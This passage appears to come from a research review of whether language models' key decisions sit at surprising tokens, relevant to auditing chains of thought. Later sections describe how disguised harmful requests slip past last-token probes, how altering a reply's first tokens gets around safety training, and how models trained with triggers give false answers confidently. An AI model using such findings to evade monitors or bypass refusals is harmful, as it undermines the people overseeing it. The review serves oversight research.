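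This nearly reversed the result. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier step had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. A smaller model based on Llama showed the same pattern. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until the 13th sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. Demanding an immediate answer did not reveal this sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

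The sentences about plans and doubts were also the most likely to change in meaning when the model rewrote them, whereas calculations usually stayed much the same. Unpredictable sentences therefore tend to be more influential. This isn't just because they change more often, since the comparison included only replacements with a different meaning. But Bogdan and colleagues measured how much the meaning of sentences varied, not the entropy of individual tokens. Their estimates are also least reliable for sentences that rarely change, because few of the replacements differ in meaning.

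### Most uncertain tokens are not forks

The evidence suggests that searching for high-entropy tokens finds most forks (good recall) but also returns many tokens that aren't forks (poor precision).

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with planning tokens. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped them by meaning and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. A planning token is any token in one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach". Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but planning tokens made up less than 10% of that group.

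In a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens, an auditor who read the 3,000 most uncertain ones would therefore find fewer than 300 planning tokens. If these were 60% of all the planning tokens, the auditor would have found twice as many as by reading 3,000 tokens at random. Even if they were all of the planning tokens, the auditor would have found only a little over three times as many.

This comparison probably understates entropy's precision at finding forks, because a list of planning phrases leaves out some forks, such as the "9" in the physics question. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's confidence to choose where to branch. The method most often chose variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "+", and 83% of its branching points came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. Some uncertain tokens outside the planning phrases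 may therefore be real decisions about the mathematics.

Many other unpredictable tokens are choices between equivalent wordings. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of a model uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's", which raises the entropy but doesn't affect the answer. They therefore use entropy only to choose candidate forks. For each response, they take the five positions with the highest entropy, try three alternative tokens at each, and generate ten continuations from each alternative, 150 in total. A position counts as a fork if more than half of the continuations from any one alternative end in a different answer.

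They applied this to models that judge whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. In the most accurate model, the forks included "different" and "not", which express the judgement. In models trained in other ways, the forks were more often general connecting words such as "but" and "if". The method improves precision but not recall, because it tests only positions that entropy has already selected.

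Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split entropy into parts to see where the uncertainty comes from. They call connecting words and formatting "scaffold" and everything else "content". If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, then:

H = H(s) + s × H(scaffold) + (1 − s) × H(content)

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the next token is a scaffold token, and the other two are the uncertainty about which token it would be if it is one and if it isn't. Between two thoughts, a model may give substantial probability to both "So" and the start of the next equation, even when the equation itself is fully predictable. In an example that Papamichalis and Ruane constructed, such a position has more total entropy than one in the middle of a calculation, but only a sixteenth as much uncertainty about content.

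In models trained heavily on mathematics or on the reasoning of larger models, the scaffold terms made up 26 to 41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy, compared with only 0 to 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. Connecting words like those on Wang and colleagues' list have the highest average entropy of any tokens, but most high-entropy positions are uncertain mainly for other reasons. Still, some connecting words affect what comes next. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connecting word carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it.

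Even "wait", which often introduces a change of direction, isn't always unpredictable or important. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the 100 responses that used "wait" most, the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88, or a surprisal of about 0.13 nats. Part of the reason is repetition, since inserting one "wait" into a response made another about 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions. When the researchers stopped the model from writing "wait", "however", "but" and similar words, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems hardly changed and its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The model didn't need these tokens, though it may have reconsidered its work using other words.

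Uncertainty about wording also continues after the outcome is settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example in which a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solves a geometry problem. During the first quarter of the text, the model repeatedly set up a calculation, made mistakes and corrected them, and its estimated chance of success moved between 62% and 100%. A method that looks for shifts in the model's beliefs placed all ten of its branching points there. Choosing points by entropy put six of the ten in the later part, where every sampled continuation reached the correct answer. This is one example, chosen to illustrate the belief-shift method, but an auditor could easily run into the same problem.

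High-entropy tokens also tend to occur close together. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that choosing branching points by token entropy used most of the sampling budget on repeated samples from one short passage. Choosing them by the entropy of whole sentences spread the branching points more evenly through the text. An auditor who can examine only a few positions could spread them out in the same way, by ranking sentences by entropy and taking one or two tokens from each.

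## What do models compute at predictable tokens?

A predictable token can barely change the probability of any outcome, but a model can still store information there for later positions. The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from experiments that find important information at predictable tokens. Some models summarise earlier text at commas and full stops, some select a rhyme before they start the line that ends in it, and some compute their final answer before they write any reasoning.

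### Information a model holds and information it uses

Many of these findings start with a probe, which doesn't show whether the model uses the information it detects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, though the task requires no planning.

Researchers test whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, then copy an activation from one run into the other. In ablation, they remove information from an activation, and in steering, they add a vector that represents something, such as a particular rhyme. Researchers learn the most about a position when they alter it alone. If they steer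 many tokens at once and the output changes, they can't tell at which of those tokens the vector mattered.

### Punctuation as memory

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence that models store summaries at punctuation. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. An invitation to a gala arrives, and the model has to choose "excited" or "nervous" to complete a sentence about how one of the two people feels.

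The researchers patched what attention could carry forward from phrases such as "John hates parties," and fixed the amount of attention on each token so that the model couldn't attend to other tokens instead. Patching the whole phrases, including the commas, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Patching only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and patching only the two commas by 37%. The commas therefore mattered about as much as the words before them, although a comma has no sentiment of its own.

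Models may rely more on these summaries as text gets longer. Tigges and colleagues used full stops instead and added irrelevant sentences after each preference. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when there was no added text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 extra tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern in real one-sentence film reviews. They selected reviews that contained commas and that the model classified correctly, then removed the direction in its activations that represents sentiment. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half as much, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Because the researchers changed only the activations, this is good evidence that the model uses the sentiment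 information stored at commas. But it covers only one simple property in small, old models.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) took a single token's activations from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from the activations of determiners and punctuation and worst from those of nouns. One plausible reason is that a noun's activations have to represent the noun itself, which leaves less room for context than in a full stop's activations. The pattern also resembles the way readers slow down at the ends of sentences.

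Reconstruction shows that the context is there, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation and common function words from test questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation, and to 35.1% without punctuation or function words. Accuracy still fell to 40.3% when GPT-4o chose deletions meant to preserve the meaning. This is weak evidence that these tokens store context, because the deletions also make the questions harder to parse and unlike the text the model was trained on.

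Holding a lot of context may not take much processing. Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured how closely a single matrix multiplication could reproduce the change in a token's activation from one layer to the next. The match tended to be closer for tokens that held more context, though the correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.56 across 13 models. Punctuation may mostly collect information that the model worked out at other tokens. That would weaken the evidence against concentrated computation, but an auditor could still learn a lot by reading the information collected at punctuation.

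### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known example of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In Anthropic's example, the first line of a couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the model already represented two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit".

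*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model used these representations. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the last word. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model produced that word even though it didn't rhyme.

The line break is easy to predict because "grab it," completes the first line of the couplet. Once the model has planned "rabbit", that word should have low surprisal too. Ranking tokens by surprisal could therefore miss both the line break, where the model held its plan, and the planned word.

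Most open models don't use the line break in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at the first word of the second line. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a first line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word.

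In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at a single layer changed the rhyme 63% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. In the other 13 models, patching the line break at every layer at once gave the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Patching the last word of the first line at every layer worked 76% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 75% in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe could read the rhyme at the line break in these models, but they used the copy at the rhyming word. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads around layers 28 to 30 moved most of the rhyme information from that word to the line break.

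Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues found much the same with a different method. They steered 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, one token at a time. Steering the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them, while steering the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. So in most of these models, the position that controls the rhyme is an ordinary content word, which may well be hard to predict. This result fits the hypothesis better than the famous example does.

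A model can also store a rhyme without planning for it. Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it causes the later word and also shapes the text leading up to it. They steered Qwen-3 models at the end of the first line towards a new rhyme. The larger ones, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

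Maar and colleagues found more evidence that models prepare for rhymes. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose the intended kind of rhyme more often than chance, so the second lines had set up their rhymes to some extent. The two studies used different tests, and Hanna and Ameisen's method missed some rhyme representations. Small open models probably do prepare for rhymes, but weakly.

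### Plans of a few words

Models plan more reliably over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. At the word "is", which would itself be easy to predict, the 14-billion-parameter model already represented "accountant". Switching off such representations made "an" less likely, and strengthening them where models had wrongly chosen "a" made "an" much more likely.

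*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) provides an even clearer case, from short programming tasks given to Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number, which it did by sorting them. It represented "sort" at the first tab after the function's description, before it had written any working code. That tab was almost certain because Python's grammar requires indentation there. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model wrote a program that never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

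This is one hand-picked case, and the same model often didn't plan. Given the carrot couplet, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and its representations of "habit" affected the output only when it was about to write that word. Nainani and colleagues found that the model switched between planning and improvising across similar programming tasks, and even from one token to the next.

### Answers decided before the reasoning

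A model can also hold a decision before it writes its first word of reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models questions with two possible answers. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The final colon is the same whatever the question, so the token itself carries no information about the answer. The researchers trained probes on the activation at that colon to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

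| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC at the colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe performed best where reasoning helped least. Replacing the reasoning with dots also changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models seldom needed their reasoning on these questions, but it could still change their answers. When Cox and colleagues substituted misleading reasoning on the anachronism task, every model changed more than half of its answers.

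The researchers then steered the models along the probe's direction. This flipped more answers than steering equally far in unrelated directions, which suggests that the direction represents the answer and that steering along it doesn't merely disrupt the model. In one case, a steered model falsely claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. The models evidently use the direction, but the researchers steered the tokens after the colon, not the colon itself, so these experiments don't show whether the models use the answer information at the colon.

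The same gap affects a study of decisions to use a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, probed Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the models wrote any reasoning. For both models and on both benchmarks, the probes predicted tool calls with an AUROC above 0.9. Some of this performance may reflect the content of the question rather than a decision by the model. For example, a few prompts might offer no tools, which would make the outcome obvious.

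Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest steering, GLM-Z1-9B switched to calling a tool in 79% of cases on one benchmark and 21% on the other. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model throughout the prompt and the reasoning, so the experiment shows that the steering direction influences the decision but not which position matters.

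In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. At different points in the reasoning, they estimated the model's eventual answer by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by asking another model to infer the answer from the text so far. On MMLU, where most questions mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the other model could infer the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually.

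In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 had at least 90% confidence in the final answer throughout. In one example, the model went through all four options three times without the probe's confidence changing. If a model has a 95% chance of giving a particular answer before it starts, little uncertainty remains for surprising tokens to resolve. The total steering, by Zhao and colleagues' measure, would be about a fifth of that for an answer with a 50% chance.

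Some of the visible hesitation reflected real uncertainty. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations occurred in 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident responses and 4.5% in the others. But they didn't reliably occur close to shifts in the probe's confidence. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS-120B, they tended to come before the shift. The results also changed substantially with window size. Backtracking therefore helps identify responses in which a model was uncertain, but not the token at which its confidence shifted.

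Boppana and colleagues also found that ordinary probes on single tokens performed near chance. Their successful probes combined many positions and learned how much weight to give each. The answer may therefore be readable at only some tokens, as the hypothesis predicts, but this result doesn't imply that those tokens are surprising.

### The commitment boundary

Where reasoning does change the answer, the change is often abrupt. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after i sentences, the contribution of sentence i is:

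Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest contribution the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, this contribution was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. The boundary came 13 to 23% of the way through the reasoning in gemma-4-26B-A4B, depending on the dataset, and 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. These figures exclude problems that the model could solve without reasoning.

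To test whether the model used the text on each side of the boundary, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest, the model kept its answer 61% of the time. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left everything else intact, it kept its answer 95% of the time. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The second condition was easier because the model could still read the intact reasoning behind its answer. But the later text still affected the results, since changing half of its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

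The boundary could just as easily be a predictable calculation as a fork. Suppose a model decides to solve a problem by multiplying 17 by 24. If someone forces it to answer straight away, it may guess wrongly, but after it writes "408" it will answer correctly. Its forced answer changes abruptly at that number, although the model was always likely to reach 408 and may have been almost certain of each digit when it wrote it. Levy's result limits how far a predictable token can move the probability of the eventual answer, but not how much it can change a forced answer.

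Bogdan and colleagues found this kind of difference between forced answers and resampling. A commitment boundary is therefore best understood as the point where the model has written enough to answer, which may come long after the choice that made the answer likely. Scalena and colleagues also note that commitment can occur partway through a sentence, which their method can't detect.

They then trained probes to detect the boundary from the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark. On mathematics problems held out from training, the probe for gpt-oss-20b detected the boundary in 92% of solutions and fired too early in 6%, though it picked the exact sentence in only 27%. Sentence endings evidently contain information about whether the model has settled on an answer. The probes used no other positions, so there is no comparison with surprising tokens.

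### Easy to predict, hard to continue

These researchers chose positions by their role in the text, not by their surprisal, so the positions probably vary in predictability. A fixed marker before the reasoning, or the tab after a function's description, is almost perfectly predictable. Commas and full stops are less predictable because a clause can often continue, and they are sometimes forks themselves. A comma with a probability of 30% has a surprisal of 1.2 nats, which would put it among the more surprising tokens in a model's own writing. The experiments on punctuation therefore count against the hypothesis only to the extent that the punctuation was predictable.

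Many of these tokens also come just before an open choice. A line break precedes the first word of a new line, "is" precedes "a" or "an", and the tab precedes the first word of the program. At such positions, the token just read may have low surprisal while the entropy of the next one is high. An auditor who ranked positions by entropy might find some of the plans that ranking by surprisal would miss.

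Using entropy to find them would miss some. In the example with the song, Qwen3-4B began its reasoning with almost the same words whether or not it went on to call the tool, so those words didn't reveal what it would do. The probe estimated a 16% chance of a tool call before the model wrote any of them.

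## Where in a transcript do refusal, deception and reward hacking show?

The evidence on forks and plans comes mostly from mathematics, rhymes and factual questions. An overseer is more likely to look for a failed refusal, a lie or reward hacking, and the hypothesis predicts that each will show at a few improbable tokens. Evidence of refusal is concentrated at a few tokens, but most of them are easy to predict. Evidence of a harmful request is spread over the prompt. For deception and reward hacking, most measurements are averages over long stretches of text, so they reveal little about individual tokens.

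### Refusal and the first token of a reply

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training in chat models mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The rest of the reply tends to follow from those tokens, so changing them was often enough to get around the training. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, which could let them change course.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning models use that chance. They gave four open models 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless requests, and trained a linear probe on the last-layer activation at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. They scored harmful and harmless requests separately, so the probe could not succeed only by telling the two apart. It may still have partly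 measured how harmful a request looked, rather than a decision by the model.

A classifier that saw only the text of that first token did little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B and about 0.50 in the other three models. In Olmo-3-7B-Think it was exactly 0.500 with no variation, which would happen if the model almost always began with the same predictable word. The activation at that token was still informative, perhaps partly because last-layer activations mostly represent the next token, and the second word may already differ between refusals and compliant replies.

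The information appeared even earlier, before the model had written anything. When Ri and colleagues trained probes at 20 points along the prompt, the signal was weak over most of it and rose sharply near the end. During the reasoning, the gap between the activations of refusing and complying runs was wide at the first token, narrowed through the middle and widened again towards the end. An auditor can find the end of the prompt and the start and end of the reasoning from the chat structure, without computing surprisal.

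Ri and colleagues also measured how much the later reasoning matters. They cut chains of thought off at different points and generated eight replies from each cut-off. If q is the share of those replies that refuse, their measure of disagreement is:

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when the replies are evenly split and 0 when they all agree. A split of 95% to 5% gives 0.19. The average was already below 0.2 in every model after the first 20% of the reasoning, so replies from the same cut-off mostly agreed with each other. This doesn't quite show that they agreed with the reply the full reasoning would have produced.

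Reasoning reversed the majority decision on 3 to 30% of prompts compared with the same model answering directly, depending on the model and the type of request. But visible changes of mind were a poor guide to where this happened. In about 74% of the passages that switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, at least 95% of sampled replies already had the same outcome. An auditor who looked for hesitation would therefore mostly read passages where the outcome was already nearly certain.

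### A predictable token with a large effect

Changing the first token can matter a great deal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same Llama and Qwen families. They measured how strongly each model's activations pointed in directions associated with refusal. This refusal signal was similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful request. At the first generated token, it stayed high in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models. Relative to the strength of the signal, the gap between the two models widened by 189% in one pair and only 20% in another.

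Most of the reasoning models' responses began with "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal. When the researchers forced the first token to be a safety-related word such as "Safety", the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful compliance fell from 37% to 4%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 49% to 20%. An eight-token phrase about thinking of safety first reduced the rates less, to 11% and 25%. Some of the effect may come from removing "Okay".

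The effect depended on where the change was made. Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any word, to make the models safer. At the start of the reasoning, it cut harmful compliance to 2% and 5%. With a similar token trained for the start of the prompt, the rates were 42% and 65%, no better than with no token. The token at the start of the reasoning also made the models refuse more harmless requests, up from 5% to 12% in one model and from 13% to 37% in the other.

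This is a clear example of concentration in a predictable token. The model would hardly ever have written anything other than "Okay", so the word is barely a fork by Zhao and colleagues' definition. Yet replacing it with a very improbable word changes many outcomes. An auditor who ranked tokens by surprisal would put "Okay" near the bottom.

### The words of a refusal

Other researchers have asked which words matter, rather than which positions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had safety training, with its base model. Both processed the trained model's safe replies to harmful questions. At each position, the researchers calculated how much more probability the trained model gave to each item in the vocabulary:

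Δ(v) = p_trained(v) − p_base(v)

They averaged this over positions and replies, and called the 50 items with the highest averages "safety tokens". The top ten include "cannot" and "assistant", but also "I", "or", "but" and the comma.

Adding 5 to the logit of each safety token at every step, which multiplies its odds by about 148, cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%. When random tokens were boosted by the same amount, the rate was 35.0%. This comparison may exaggerate the safety tokens' advantage, because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and a rare token can remain unlikely even at 148 times its usual odds.

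Completely blocking the 50 safety tokens raised the success rate only to 41.5%. The model still responded safely to 58.5% of the prompts, down from 66.5%, so most of its safe behaviour didn't depend on any of these tokens. The list also doesn't help much in choosing which positions to check, because it includes "I" and commas, which occur in almost every text.

The method selects tokens that safety training made more predictable, so they tend to have low surprisal in the trained model and higher surprisal in the base model. An auditor who wants to find what the training changed could therefore compare the two models' surprisals. The difference may be large even where the trained model gives the token a probability close to 1.

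*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how predictable refusals are. The tests covered four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Average entropy per token was 0.48 to 0.91 in safe replies and 1.02 to 1.41 in harmful ones. Words that pointed out a risk had the lowest entropy, followed by general text, then words that signalled willingness to help.

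Entropy therefore tends to be lower where a model refuses than where it gives in, but the two groups overlap considerably. The standardised differences between their averages ranged from 0.58 to 1.02, which would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.76 if both groups were normally distributed with the same spread.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, which trains models repeatedly on the same refusals. They interpret high entropy in harmful replies as a conflict between that training and the attack. A simpler explanation for some of the gap could be that refusals are formulaic, while a detailed answer can be worded in many ways. Detailed answers to harmless questions might therefore have high entropy too.

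The researchers then trained the models to prefer their own low-entropy replies, without labelling which replies were safe. The share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. This supports the claim that its low-entropy replies to such prompts were mostly refusals. High entropy could give an auditor a reason to check a reply to a harmful request, but it is a poor way to find the tokens that determine whether a model refuses.

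### Harmful requests inside a prompt

Attackers often disguise a harmful request by surrounding it with role play or other instructions. Some monitors look for such requests with a probe on the last token of the prompt, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this design in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes detected about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 64 to 87% of the same requests in disguise. Giving the probe more capacity didn't reliably improve detection.

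The evidence the probes missed seemed to be earlier in the prompt. Doda located the original request in 279 of the missed attacks and applied the same probes there. The score was high at the request in all 279 cases but had fallen by the last token.

One fix is to score every token and take the maximum. This flagged every disguised attack, but it also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, those harmless prompts averaged 0.229 at the last token and 0.998 at their highest-scoring token. High scores at the harmful requests are weaker evidence than they first appear, because almost any prompt has a high score somewhere.

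Taking the maximum score across tokens gives a probe many chances to be wrong. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-token prompt would have an 87% chance of at least one. These probes were also trained only on last tokens, so their scores elsewhere may be unreliable. An auditor who looks only at the most suspicious tokens in a transcript could have the same problem, whether the ranking comes from a probe or from surprisal.

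Doda had more success with the order of the activations. The method compresses each activation to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moving between a few unseen states. One learns from harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. For a sequence z of T activations, the score is:

s = (1/T) × [ln p_harmful(z) − ln p_harmless(z)]

The monitor caught 652 of the 696 attacks that the last-token probes had missed. It flagged 6 to 15% of the harmless lookalikes, compared with 23 to 36% for those probes. Combining evidence across the user's whole text was more reliable than relying on any one token. Doda did not measure whether the tokens of the harmful request were surprising.

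### Trends in entropy

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tried to detect harmful requests from the entropy of the model's predictions as it read the prompt. They used the logit lens to compute entropy at intermediate layers and checked whether it tended to rise or fall across the prompt.

One of their measures, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of positions. It is the number of pairs in which entropy rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the entropies at four positions are 4, 3, 3.5 and 2 nats. Entropy falls in five of the six pairs and rises in one, so τ is −0.67. Reversing the order changes τ to 0.67 but leaves the average at 3.1 nats. A simpler measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the expected direction.

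These are the AUROCs for separating one set of harmful requests from ordinary chat prompts, about two thirds of the way through each network:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Monotonicity | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |

Trends in entropy worked more consistently than average entropy, though the average did better than τ in Qwen. Entropy tended to fall over harmful requests in Llama and Qwen but to rise in Gemma, so a monitor would have to learn the direction for each model. The last layer, which produces the probabilities an auditor would normally have, was less useful than the intermediate layer. Across six pairs of datasets, Gemma's average AUROC for τ dropped from 0.80 at the intermediate layer to 0.46 at the last one.

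The method failed on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Average AUROCs for monotonicity fell from 0.94 to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen, and from 0.76 to 0.44 in Gemma, so the harmless prompts often scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is constructed more than whether it is harmful. The trend is also a property of the whole prompt, so it doesn't direct an auditor to any particular token.

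### Deception

If lying required unusual processing, a model's uncertainty might rise when it lies. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidently Deceptive* by instructing three models to answer the same questions truthfully or falsely. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the instruction to answer falsely raised average entropy by 0.16 to 0.23 nats in GPT-OSS-20B and by 0.04 to 0.08 nats in GLM-4.7-Flash. It lowered entropy by 0.06 to 0.14 nats in Qwen3-32B, so lying evidently does not shift entropy in the same direction in every model.

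Asad and colleagues also studied unrequested deception, in scenarios where the model had a reason to mislead. Another model read the question, reasoning and answer and judged whether each response was deceptive. They then tried to detect the deceptive responses from how improbable their tokens were on average. The AUROC was about 0.60 on both benchmarks for Qwen, and 0.52 and 0.74 for GLM. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.75 on one benchmark, but with only 33 deceptive responses.

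Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true worked better in Qwen and GLM, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.88. Asking also requires no access to token probabilities.

Average token probabilities could hide a few very surprising tokens at the point where the model lies. But an auditor who reads the most surprising token in each transcript will find a very improbable one whether or not the model lied. The least probable token in a response had an average probability between 0.3% and 4.9% across all models, datasets and instructions, including the instruction to answer correctly.

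One result does suggest that the extra unpredictability can be in the false answer itself. On the ethical dilemmas, the average probability of the tokens in Qwen's final answer fell from 97% under the neutral instruction to between 77% and 85% under the instructions to answer falsely, while the average for the reasoning before it stayed at about 60%. The other two models showed no such drop, with answer tokens averaging 94 to 97% under either instruction. The researchers could locate the final answer in only 72 to 94% of Qwen's responses.

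A model can also learn to give false answers confidently. Asad and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever a prompt contained a harmless trigger, such as a woman's name. In five of six combinations of model and trigger, false answers had lower token probabilities than correct ones, and these probabilities separated the two with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.98. In the sixth, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, the AUROC was 0.45, so the trained false answers were about as predictable as correct ones. That model also rated its false answers as very likely to be true. Asad and colleagues suggest that such models behave as if they believe the answers, in which case this may not be deception.

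Activations did not show any more clearly where deception occurs. Asad and colleagues trained probes that recognised deception well when a model was judging a finished response (AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96). When applied to activations averaged over the model's own writing, the probes did no better than some random directions. In Qwen, the scores were somewhat higher for the final answer alone than for the whole response, but still not clearly better than chance. Averaging may have hidden a signal at particular tokens. Torrielli and colleagues described single activations in lying transcripts, an approach better suited to finding such a signal.

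### Longer reasoning when lying

Lying may take extra work spread over many tokens. In people, lies usually take longer to produce than truthful answers. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in three reasoning models. The models answered 210 multiple-choice questions while playing a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth.

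All three models typically used fewer reasoning tokens when telling the truth than when lying, by 10.3% in Gemma-4-e4b, 50.9% in GPT-OSS-120B and 68.0% in Qwen-3.5-9b. The Gemma figure excludes responses without reasoning, which made up 28% of its truthful trials and 6% of its lying ones.

The models often identified the correct answer, ruled it out, and then chose among the three wrong ones. They also spent time working out what the role required. These steps may explain some of the extra tokens. But the indifferent role didn't require the models to avoid the truth, and two of them still reasoned about as long in that role as when lying, while Qwen reasoned 29% longer. The extra length may therefore reflect an unusual instruction rather than deception.

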